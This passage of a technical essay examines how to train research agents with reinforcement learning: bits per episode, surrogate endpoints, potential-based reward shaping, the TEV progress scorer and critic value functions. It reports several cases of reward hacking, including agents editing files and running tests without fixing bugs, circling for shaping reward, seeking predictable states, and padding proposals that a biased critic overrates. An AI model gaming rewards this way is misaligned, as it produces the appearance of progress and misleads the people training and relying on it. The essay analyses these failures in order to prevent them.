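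DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone after pretraining. Schulman counts 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million episodes. Even if each episode provided a full bit of information, the total would be less than a megabyte. His own experiments on MATH, a set of competition problems, used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gave at most 320,000 bits. He predicted that the model would need very few adjustable parameters to absorb so little information. To test this, he froze the original model and trained only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Training even the smallest adapter, with about 3 million parameters, worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters of the original model.

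Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, training just 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, an update of 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Part of that gain may come from how they posed the problems, because the same untrained model scores 88% elsewhere in the paper. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six maths tests, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training the whole model raised it to 55.2%.

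So a large improvement can fit into 208 bits. The model could probably already do the maths and had to change only its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Morris and colleagues offer this as one theory, and they warn that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems and that the findings may not extend beyond maths. A Llama model barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters.

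In their experiment, training on GSM8K took 90,000 episodes (three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each) to find an update of at most 208 bits. That is at most one bit for about every 430 episodes. The eight-week example could supply at most 15 bits in a year, and real training may yield far less.

The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge tried to explain this success in July 2026. He had at first agreed with Ord's reasoning and was puzzled by how quickly reinforcement learning worked. It can take a language model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes produces strong gains in just ten steps.

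Millidge answers that a pass/fail mark provides far less information than pretraining does, but all of it is about success. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a task succeeds, so most of their information is noise for someone who cares only about success. Morris and colleagues argue similarly that when a model attempts the same problem many times, features of its answers that are associated with success keep getting reinforced, while the rest cancel out.

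Millidge supports this by comparing reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token. Imitation provides a signal at every token, so by the bit-counting argument, it should easily beat reinforcement learning, but Millidge says it does worse in practice. Morris and colleagues found something similar when they trained 13 parameters, with imitation reaching only 83% on GSM8K. However, their model imitated solutions from a dataset instead of its own, so the experiment doesn't directly test Millidge's claim.

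Millidge's reply has a gap when applied to research. It assumes, as he says in a footnote, that the reward measures exactly what the trainers want. That is reasonable for a maths problem with a known answer, and nearly so for a full-scale pretraining run if the comparison is fair. But a reviewer's opinion or a citation count may measure something different, and then the few bits it provides lose the advantage that made them valuable.

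Ord had already acknowledged that some bits are worth more than others. He writes that knowing whether you succeeded is nearly always relevant to a task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. He thinks the shortage of information will limit the breadth of what systems learn. Reinforcement learning can make a system superb at one thing, such as Go, without improving it at others, whereas pretraining improved models at thousands of things they weren't specifically trained to do. If he is right, an agent trained on pretraining experiments might become very good at those but stay mediocre at designing a drug trial. Millidge also expects agents' abilities to be uneven in this way.

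### Expensive is different from impossible

Millidge concedes that the bit count is correct and that reinforcement learning works only on models that are already strong. It can teach a task that requires only a small change to the model, but it couldn't teach a model language from scratch. He and Patel agree that developers therefore have to give the model suitable training beforehand, until some of its attempts succeed.

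When a model succeeds sometimes, the strength of the information argument depends on how much each attempt costs. At a 1% success rate, the trainers need about 100 attempts to get a group with both successes and failures. At a 5% success rate, increasing the group size from 8 to 128, the size used in the 25-minute pretraining experiments, reduces the share of groups that fail completely from 66% to about 0.1%. A model with a low success rate can therefore still learn if the trainers can afford enough attempts. Full-scale pretraining runs are expensive, so the argument is strong in the eight-week example.

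In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also used OpenAI's published charts for its o1 and o3 models to estimate that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning gives the same gain as letting a model use 100 times as much computation when it answers. He argues that such an increase was practical only because developers started with so little. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much computation as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises total training computation from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once the two are equal, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

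Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, calls the evidence for the 10,000 figure thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of the original chart, and the slopes are based on a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. One method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO on comparable tests, though at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI's criticism seems right. Another reason not to apply the figure to research is that it comes mainly from competition maths, where checking an answer costs almost nothing, so it leaves out the experiments that would account for most of the cost of a research agent.

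If the success rate is exactly zero, however, more attempts won't help. In practice, it is hard to tell a rate of zero from a low one. The developers in the eight-week example would need 59 full-scale failures in a row to be 95% confident that their agent's success rate was below 5%.

When an agent never succeeds at a task, its trainers can still change what it practises. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model to find a path through a graph, a network of connected points. When the starting model never found the right path, methods that gave denser rewards, encouraged variety or improved credit assignment all failed. After easier versions of the task were added to the training, the model eventually solved the hard version with the same learning algorithm.

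Partial credit did work in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), on programming problems that the starting model had never solved. The trainers first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. That reward alone soon stopped helping, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. But those few were enough for the trainers to switch to a strict pass/fail reward, after which the model learned to solve nearly all the problems when allowed several attempts. The two results are compatible, since the methods and tasks differed and partial credit helps only if some failures score better than others. The eight-week run would need a score that ranks proposals that nearly worked above those that could never have worked.

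## Rewarding measured progress before the result is known

An agent would learn more from an eight-week run if its developers could score its proposal before the run ended. They could reward the result of a one-day pilot, or reward the agent step by step as its work gets closer to completion. Both rewards are proxies, so the agent learns the right lesson only if raising the proxy also improves the final result.

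### When can an early measurement stand in for a late one?

Medical researchers have a name for such a stand-in, a *surrogate endpoint*. They want to know whether a drug prevents deaths, but deaths can take years to count, so trials often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states it, once you know the surrogate and the patient's characteristics before treatment, knowing which treatment the patient received tells you nothing more about the final outcome:

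$$A \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Here A is the treatment, Y is the final outcome, S is the surrogate, X is what was known beforehand, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

Correlation alone doesn't meet this criterion. Heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats die more often than those with few, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress the extra beats. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing whether this saved lives. Patients could enter the trial only after a drug had suppressed their extra beats, and then randomly received either that drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate. They must have harmed patients in some other way, most likely by provoking more dangerous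 rhythms.

A surrogate can also fail when an unmeasured factor affects both it and the final outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such a factor makes a treatment's long-term benefit look larger than it is. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the final outcome, as when a change to a service raises short-term engagement but causes more users to leave in the long run.

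For a research agent, the treatment is the proposal. The one-day pilot meets Prentice's criterion only if, once the developers know its result, the content of the proposal gives them no more information about the eight-week run. This is hard to satisfy because two proposals could have the same pilot result but very different results after eight weeks. A higher learning rate may lower the loss quickly at first but make no difference later, while more varied data may help only in a long run. If an experienced developer would still want to read the proposal after seeing the pilot result, the pilot probably isn't a valid surrogate on its own.

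### Combining several early measurements

Several early measurements together may capture what one misses. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed a method for this called the *surrogate index*, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) summarises. Researchers take historical records that contain both early and late measurements and fit a function that predicts the late outcome from the early ones:

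$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

In a new experiment, researchers measure only the early outcomes, feed them into the prediction function μ, and compare the average predictions for the treated and control groups.

In the eight-week example, the developers might measure each proposal's improvement in a one-day pilot and again in a pilot with ten times the computation. Suppose past full-scale runs show that the final improvement is about 0.3 times the first figure plus 0.5 times the second. A proposal that improves the loss by 0.05 and then 0.01 has an index of 0.020, and one that improves it by 0.03 both times has an index of 0.024. The index ranks the steadier proposal higher even though it did worse in the one-day pilot. (These numbers are also invented.)

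The method has worked in at least one commercial test. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's estimates of a treatment's effect with estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. With more than one month of early data, the two were statistically indistinguishable. The index's estimates were also more precise, because it leaves out random variation in long-term revenue unrelated to the treatment.

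Many companies use a simpler method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on how companies estimate the long-run effects of online experiments, identifies the "autosurrogate" as the simplest version. Analysts take the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiply it by a conversion factor, and treat the result as the long-run effect. Developers who assume that a 2% gain in a pilot means a 2% gain at full scale are using an autosurrogate with a conversion factor of 1.

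The surrogate index needs two assumptions besides Prentice's. The comparison between treated and untreated groups must be fair, which random assignment can ensure. The relationship between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the new experiment as in the historical records, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* calls *comparability*.

Comparability is the harder assumption to defend for a research agent. The historical records describe changes that people proposed, and an agent may propose different ones. Training also pushes the agent towards whatever raises the index, so its proposals move further from the records used to fit the index. The developers would need new full-scale runs to refit it, and in the eight-week example they get only 52 a year.

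### Do small runs pick the right winner?

Trainers often need only to rank proposals correctly rather than predict their exact results, because group-relative training rewards a proposal for beating the others in its group. A ranking from small runs holds at full scale when the differences between proposals are large compared with the random variation between runs, and when the proposals' benefits change with scale in roughly the same way.

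The second condition is easy to violate. Suppose proposal A lowers the loss by 2% at every scale, while proposal B lowers it by 4% in the pilot but loses half its benefit with each tenfold increase in computation. If the full-scale run uses a thousand times as much computation as the pilot, B's benefit falls to 0.5%, so A is better at full scale even though B looked better in the pilot. Further pilots with ten and a hundred times the computation of the first would reveal the problem, because B's benefit would fall to 2% and then 1%.

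Rankings have reversed like this in agent training too. Wu and colleagues trained travel-planning agents with standard GRPO and two variants designed to explore more, DAPO and ARPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO did worst, succeeding on 30.1% of test tasks compared with 36.9% and 37.5% for the variants. At 3 billion parameters, with the same reward, GRPO did best, at 48.2% compared with 45.6% and 47.5%. A developer who chose the algorithm using the smaller model would have chosen wrongly for a model twice the size. The gaps at 3 billion parameters are small enough that luck may explain them, but the variants had clearly lost their large advantage. Because the study compared training algorithms rather than pretraining changes, it doesn't show how often pretraining rankings reverse.

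Even a flawed pilot can help choose which proposals deserve a full-scale run. Suppose 5% of proposals would succeed at full scale, and the pilot passes 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 100 proposals, about 13.5 pass, and 4 of those would succeed. The success rate among proposals that get a full-scale run rises from 5% to about 30%, so the chance that all eight proposals in a group fail falls from 66% to about 6%. Using the pilot as a filter is also safer than using it as the reward, because full-scale results still determine which of the remaining proposals the update favours.

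### Rewarding the change in progress

A pilot gives an early score for a finished proposal. Trainers can also reward steps within an episode, a practice called *reward shaping*. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a classic failure in which two researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the starting point.

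In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the trainers add 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns a net 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes back and forth. If it does this forever, it earns more than it would by reaching the goal.

The cure is to subtract the 3 points when the agent moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The trainers choose a *potential* Φ(s), a number that measures progress in each state s. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, they add

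$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

When the added rewards are summed, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, which is called *telescoping*. Without discounting, if progress goes from 0 to 0.3, falls to 0.2 and ends at 0.6, the added rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. They total 0.6, just as they would if the agent had gone straight from 0 to 0.6. Likewise, an agent that leaves a level of progress and returns to it gains no net reward from the loop.

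*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains when this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose the starting state. If the last term also vanishes, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same constant, so their ranking stays the same. The last term vanishes when episodes never end, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In episodes that do end, it vanishes when the trainers set the potential of every final state to zero, including states in which the agent ran out of time. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the trainers know more about the task.

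*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of how nonzero final potentials can lead an agent to the wrong choice. The agent chooses between two endings, one worth 0 points and the other worth 100. If the 0-point ending has a potential of 1,000 and the 100-point ending has a potential of 10, shaping without discounting raises their values to 1,000 and 110, so the agent picks the 0-point ending.

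The theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that modern systems often revise their progress estimates as the agent learns, and the classical guarantee doesn't automatically cover changing estimates.

In group-relative training, shaping has no effect if trainers score whole attempts and every final potential is zero. The added rewards then total −Φ(s₀) for every attempt at a task, and subtracting the group's average removes this constant. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that with zero final potentials, every attempt that misses the goal gets the same return. To learn from a group of attempts that all failed, trainers have to give up the theorem's guarantee.

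### Building the answer before the task

Hu and colleagues made that choice in TEV. To reward partial progress they needed an exact measure of it, so they built each task backwards from its solution. One of their tasks asks the agent to turn six months of messy retail data into a clean database and two reports. Its construction goes as follows:

1. A program generates a complete, correct set of customers, products and transactions, which Hu and colleagues call the *latent world*. It also draws up a list of errors to introduce later.
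2. It lays out the stages of the work and records which ones depend on which.
3. It writes the correct data into ordinary files and checks that it could recover the latent world exactly from them.
4. It damages the files according to the list, for instance by duplicating or deleting records.
5. The agent receives the damaged files and written instructions. The latent world stays hidden and serves as the answer key.

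The errors are reversible, so the files the agent receives still determine the correct answer.

After each turn, a scorer compares the agent's files with the hidden world at a series of checkpoints. The progress score is

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{v} w_v\, \tilde{c}_v(s)$$

where w_v is the weight of checkpoint v and the weights add up to 1. The term c̃_v is the lowest partial score among that checkpoint and everything it depends on. If the transaction table is 60% correct, a perfect monthly summary built on it can earn at most 60% of its credit. Progress also falls if the agent overwrites correct work.

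Hu and colleagues tried to make the score hard to exploit. On each task, 14 attempts at gaming the scorer had to earn zero progress. The scorer also shares no code with the strict checker that decides whether the agent has passed, so an error in one doesn't carry over to the other.

TEV's agent gets no reward for activity that leaves its files no closer to the correct ones. In *What Broke & Why*, by contrast, a 14-billion-parameter model earned partial credit for editing files, running tests and producing changes to the code. That credit gave the model something to learn from when every attempt failed, but the model learned to edit more files and run more tests without fixing the bugs.

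The reward for a whole attempt is

$$R(\tau) = \mathbb{1}[\tau\ \text{passes}] + 0.25\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big] = \mathbb{1}[\tau\ \text{passes}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

The first term is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. The sum telescopes because the agent starts with zero progress. An attempt that ends halfway earns 0.125, one that completes the work but never submits it earns 0.25, and one that passes earns 1.25.

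Hu and colleagues kept the final potential so that a near miss would earn more than an attempt that achieved nothing. If they had set it to zero, as the 1999 theorem requires, all failed attempts would have earned the same reward. The drawback is that keeping it changes the agent's goal to a mixture of passing and making progress.

They argue that the change is mild because any passing attempt still earns more than any failing one. But that ranking applies to single attempts, while training raises the average reward. Hu and colleagues show that a less successful policy can earn a higher average under the new reward when the gap between the two success rates is below 20 percentage points. For example, a policy that never passes but always gets close to completion earns about 0.25 on average. One that passes 15% of the time and achieves nothing otherwise earns 0.15 × 1.25, or about 0.19.

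At the low success rates typical of research, this limit offers little protection. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time and makes no progress when it fails gets an average reward of 0.0625. A policy that never succeeds can beat it by averaging just over 25% progress. This is a problem if partial progress doesn't lead to success later in training. In a data-repair task it probably does, because the agent has to complete the same stages to pass. But in research, an agent can keep improving at the early stages of projects that were never going to work.

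### When a small bonus takes over

Giving the progress reward a small weight doesn't always keep its influence small. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gave agents a bonus for predicting what they would see next, equal to 0.1 times the change in their prediction accuracy. The bonus could change an attempt's total reward by at most 0.1, while success on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, was worth 10. Yet every ALFWorld run that kept this bonus with standard GRPO collapsed. The agents ended up in situations they could predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks.

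The cause is dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four attempts at a task fail and their bonuses are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so the advantages are −1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Multiplying or dividing all four bonuses by ten gives the same advantages. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the agents collapsed each time. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

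DAPO's filter for uninformative groups can miss this problem. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) warns that groups of failures can pass the filter if it no longer checks the task's actual outcome. The bonuses make total rewards differ within a group, so a filter that checks total rewards keeps the group.

When no attempt in a TEV group passes, progress alone determines which attempts the update favours. Hu and colleagues cite Wang's result and argue that their bonus is safe because it measures exact progress towards the correct answer. Their training also subtracts the group's average without dividing by its spread, which avoids the amplification Wang identified. Either difference could explain why TEV didn't collapse.

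### Does it work better than a score at the end?

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on all 1,170 tasks. They tested it on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a collection of long tasks written by experts, giving it five attempts at each. The share of attempts that fully solved a task rose from 12% to 16%, and the number of tasks solved at least once rose from three to five.

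GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also solved five tasks at least once, which is the basis for the claim that TEV matches them. But each succeeded on 28% of individual attempts, so they were much more reliable. Training also helped the 27-billion-parameter model on selected tasks from the difficult command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, raising its success rate from 9% to 14% on version 3.0 and from 4% to 10% on version 4.0. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on more than half of the attempts on both versions.

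These comparisons measure the combined effect of the tasks and the reward. To isolate the reward's effect, Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same 264 tasks with different rewards.

| Reward during training | Mean score | Tasks solved at least once, of 18 | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 1 | – |
| Pass or fail at the end | 0.25 | 1 | 16.7 |
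| Current progress at every turn | 0.29 | 1 | 9.7 |
| Change in progress, compared across whole attempts | 0.28 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Change in progress, compared turn by turn (TEV) | 0.29 | 2 | 9.0 |

The mean score, which includes partial credit, rose by 0.03 or 0.04 with each of the three progress rewards but did not change with training on the end result alone. TEV's lead in fully solved tasks is only one task, with one training run per method, so it could easily be luck. The saving in computation is more convincing. The trainers discarded groups with identical rewards and ran replacements. Pass/fail scores produce such groups far more often, so training on them took nearly twice as many GPU-hours per step.

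Rewarding current progress at every turn gave the same mean score as TEV, but, as in the bicycle example, agents could keep collecting reward for work they had already done. Their attempts also grew longer and more often reached the length limit before they submitted anything.

The progress rewards worked on tasks where almost every attempt failed at first. In 24 groups of eight attempts at the retail task, half by the untrained 27-billion-parameter model and half by the trained one, no attempt passed, but progress scores varied within every group. Finer rewards matter less when a model succeeds more often. Wu and colleagues began reinforcement learning with travel planners that already succeeded on 7% to 20% of test tasks, depending on size, and compared four rewards.

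| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Success and whole categories of requirements | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| All of these and each separate requirement | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Most detailed reward first, then success only | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

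The first three results columns give success rates at travel planning for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The last column gives the largest model's average accuracy on factual questions that it could research on Wikipedia.

Rewarding success alone was never the best option, and Wu and colleagues conclude from this that it isn't enough. But it came within 3.3 percentage points of the best reward at every model size, and was second-best for the smallest and largest models. The reward that moved from detailed to sparse was the best for the two smaller models and the worst for the largest, so this ranking also did not hold for a larger model.

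They also blame overly detailed rewards for the fall in accuracy on unrelated questions, from 41.9% to 36.7%. Too much detail can't be the whole explanation, because the success-only reward also lowered accuracy, to 38.7%, while the intermediate reward raised it slightly.

All of these rewards give partial credit only after the travel plan is finished, so they make failures easier to compare but don't shorten the wait. TEV's scorer works during the episode because it can check the files against an answer key after every turn. A research agent waiting for an eight-week run has no comparable answer key.

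### A useful failure

Some experiments succeed by showing that an idea is wrong. Suppose a training run keeps crashing, and an agent runs an experiment that rules out two of four equally likely causes. The run still crashes, so a score based on working code would show no progress, but the agent's uncertainty has fallen from two bits to one. If the trainers defined progress as the share of uncertainty removed, the experiment would raise progress from 0 to 0.5.

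*CIGPO* (2026) trains agents that read evidence to answer questions, and rewards them for the information they gain at intermediate turns. With ordinary GRPO, every answer eventually broke the required format, so all attempts got the same penalty and learning stopped. The information reward prevented this because it still varied between attempts. However, the paper suggests that a simpler signal that also varied might have worked as well, so the result doesn't show that the agents learned to seek better evidence.

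If the agent also supplies the probabilities, it can earn reward by becoming more confident without learning anything, or by choosing experiments with predictable results, much as Wang's agents chose predictable situations. In a task built like TEV's, the trainers know the true cause and could check whether the causes the agent ruled out are actually false.

TEV's reward already gives failed experiments some indirect credit. Each turn's return includes all later progress, so an experiment that leads the agent to the correct repair shares in the reward for that repair. But a failed experiment earns nothing if the project ends with the hypothesis refuted, which is often the honest conclusion in research. Trainers could reward these experiments too by building tasks whose correct answer is that the hypothesis is false.

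### Research without an answer key

TEV's method can't be extended directly to open research, because it starts from the correct answer, and nobody can build a hidden solution to an unsolved question. Without a hidden solution, nothing guarantees that full progress means a correct result.

Some open problems have a natural measure of progress. For example, the lowest possible loss of a language model is unknown, but developers can reward each improvement on the best result so far. If those improvements come from small runs, developers still need to find out whether they hold at full scale. Other problems, such as explaining why a training method works, have no such measure. Milestones like reviewing the literature or finishing an analysis are easy to count, but rewarding them risks rewarding activity rather than progress, as with the file edits in *What Broke & Why*.

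Klassen notes that the best measure of progress to use in shaping (the potential) is the return that an optimal policy could expect from the current state onward, which would make the original task easy to learn. For an unfinished research project, this is how well the project is likely to turn out. Nobody knows that in advance, but a model can learn to estimate it from finished projects.

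## Critics that predict the result

A *critic*, also called a *value function*, is a model that estimates how well an unfinished project will turn out. Its target is the average return from the present state onward, assuming that the present policy carries on with the work:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G \mid s\,]$$

Here s is the state of the project, π is the policy, and G is the return. In the eight-week example, the only reward is 1 for a proposal that holds up at full scale, so the critic's target is the probability of success.

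A critic forecasts the final score. This differs from a proxy measurement, such as the loss after a one-day pilot, and from a reviewer's judgment of how good the proposal is, though the critic can use both as evidence. The forecast assumes a particular policy, so the correct forecast changes as the agent learns. The same half-written proposal is likely to score higher if the agent usually finishes such proposals well. The forecast also covers only rewards still to come, so if the reward is improvement, an excellent project with nothing left to improve has a value of zero.

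A critic also learns to predict only the reward used to train it. If developers train it on pilot results, even a perfect critic can't forecast full-scale runs better than the pilots do.

### Credit from changes in the prediction

Trainers can assign credit to a decision by comparing the critic's predictions before and after it. Suppose that at the start of a project in the eight-week example, the critic predicts a 0.05 chance of success. The agent tests a new data mix in a one-day pilot, and the good result raises the prediction to 0.20. The agent then adds an untested change to the learning rate, which lowers the prediction to 0.10. Finally, it launches the full-scale run, which succeeds.

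The credit for each decision is the *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The reward r_t is 0 until the run succeeds, and the discount factor γ is 1 here. A finished project has a value of 0 because no rewards remain.

| Decision | Prediction before | Prediction after | Reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the data mix in a pilot | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.15 |
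| Add the learning-rate change | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Launch the full-scale run | 0.10 | 0 (finished) | 1 | +0.90 |

The credits sum to 0.95, which is the final result minus the original prediction, because the predictions in between cancel, as progress scores do in potential-based shaping.

The launch gets by far the most credit, mostly because of luck. If the critic is right that such launches succeed 10% of the time, nine launches in ten get −0.10 and one gets +0.90, so the average credit for launching is zero. In general, when the critic is exactly right, the average credit for a decision equals its true advantage.

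The first two credits are available within about a day, so the developers could use them to update the policy while the full-scale run is still going. Using a prediction in place of a result that hasn't arrived is called *bootstrapping*. *Temporal-difference learning* trains the critic in the same way, by moving each prediction a little towards the next one. With a step size of 0.1, the first prediction would rise from 0.05 to 0.065. The developers could instead wait and train every prediction towards the final result.

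Early credit is only as accurate as the critic that assigns it. If the critic overrates long, confident proposals by 0.10, the agent earns +0.10 each time it pads a proposal. When the full-scale result arrives, the correction applies only to the launch, so the padding keeps its reward.

*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2016, lets trainers choose how far to trust the critic. It works backwards from the end of the episode:

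$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$$

The setting λ ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, each decision gets only the change in the critic's prediction immediately after that decision. At 1, each decision gets the final result minus the critic's prediction just before that decision.

| Decision | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the data mix in a pilot | +0.15 | +0.325 | +0.95 |
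| Add the learning-rate change | −0.10 | +0.35 | +0.80 |
| Launch the full-scale run | +0.90 | +0.90 | +0.90 |

With λ at 1, the critic's errors no longer bias the comparison between decisions, because each prediction was made before the agent chose. But the learning-rate change gets +0.80 even though it made success less likely, and only averaging over many episodes would correct this. With λ at 0, the trainers see the mistake at once if the critic is good. If the critic has learned nothing and always predicts 0.05, however, the three credits are 0, 0 and +0.95, so the launch gets all the credit for work done earlier.

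### The case for critics on long tasks

In Patel's 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, points out that when the only score comes at the end, a model working on a long task learns nothing until it proposes a solution. A chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. A model that spends a thousand steps on a mathematical approach and finds it unpromising could immediately penalise the decision to try it.

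He thinks trainers can do everything without a value function that they can do with one, "just more slowly". The difference hardly matters for a chess program, but when each research result takes eight weeks, a large enough gain in speed could decide whether training is practical.

Sutskever also describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions act on a person's value function, which evolution partly built in. The story illustrates why an agent might need a sense of how things are going, but it is one case recalled from memory and gives little guidance on how to train a language model.

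Patel's summary in *Richard Sutton* (2025) says that Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks language models can't learn on the job, and that an agent that could would need no separate training phase. According to Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, a summary of the same interview, an agent learns from long-term goals through temporal-difference learning, by predicting future outcomes along the way. This fits Sutton's criticism, because an agent that learns continuously has to learn from something before it reaches a distant goal. But trainers can apply temporal-difference learning to language models whether or not he is right about them.

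Critics also help with two problems in group-relative training. They supply the expected score without a group, so a single attempt can produce an update. They also make it possible to learn from a batch in which every attempt fails. A failed proposal with a predicted success of 0.30 gets −0.30 in total, while one with a predicted success of 0.01 gets only −0.01.

Neither Sutskever nor Sutton offers an experiment in these interviews. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) provides some evidence from classical reinforcement learning. It compared GRPO with critic-based methods on simple games and control problems and concluded that learned critics remain essential when the horizon is long. However, those agents learned from scratch, whereas a research agent starts as a capable language model.

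### Why language-model training dropped critics

Most recent methods for training reasoning models use the average score of a group of attempts instead of a critic. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* calls this choice largely pragmatic. Critics take a lot of compute to train at the scale of large language models, since the standard design makes the critic as big as the policy, and they often fail when rewards are sparse and reasoning is long. The group average requires only extra attempts, which take little time or compute in mathematics.

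Patel raised a further objection with Sutskever, which Patel recalled from the DeepSeek-R1 paper. The range of possible reasoning paths is so wide that it may be hard to learn what an unfinished path is worth. In programming, for example, a model may start with a wrong idea, then go back and fix it, so an unfinished path that looks bad can still lead to a good program. Sutskever called this objection a "lack of faith in deep learning". He said the value of an unfinished path might be difficult to learn, but he expects deep learning to manage it.

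The objection applies to critics that predict inaccurately, since a correct value function accounts for the chance that the agent will recover. If an agent usually fixes its first mistake, the critic should predict a good result even while the agent's code is broken. Whether a critic can learn this depends on how many such recoveries are in its training data.

One older project suggests that critics could work on reasoning if they were initialised well. In their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), Ross Taylor recalls training Llama 2 at Meta on mathematics with PPO, which usually relies on a critic. His team initialised the critic from a strong model that had already learned to score finished answers. This gave the best internal results on mathematics and reasoning at the time, but Meta never published them. The model also didn't learn to reconsider its own reasoning.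 Taylor attributes the later success of DeepSeek and OpenAI to better base models, more computation and longer contexts. If he is right, the success of DeepSeek-R1 is little evidence that critics were the obstacle to earlier progress.

Several methods now aim to reduce the compute critics need or make them more reliable. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* replaces one large critic with several small ones, each trained on a different share of the prompts. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes research reports. The company StepFun also trained this agent with PPO. At the end of each episode, a model grades the report against a rubric and provides the episode's only reward. PPO can run without a learned critic, so the choice of PPO alone is weak evidence of a return to learned critics.

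The argument most relevant to slow experiments comes from General Reasoning, whose president, Chengxi Taylor, says that in the company's experience training normally tolerates episodes up to eight policy updates old. Episodes that take weeks exceed that limit, so the GPUs have to sit idle until results arrive. A critic lets training continue on predicted outcomes, but it introduces *bias*, meaning that the policy also learns the critic's mistakes. Taylor and Taylor say that trainers can wait, use stale episodes or trust predictions, and that each option has a drawback.

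A critic's bias also weakens the best defence of pass/fail rewards, which is Millidge's argument that they carry little information but all of it concerns success. A critic's prediction also contains the critic's errors.

### One prediction per research decision

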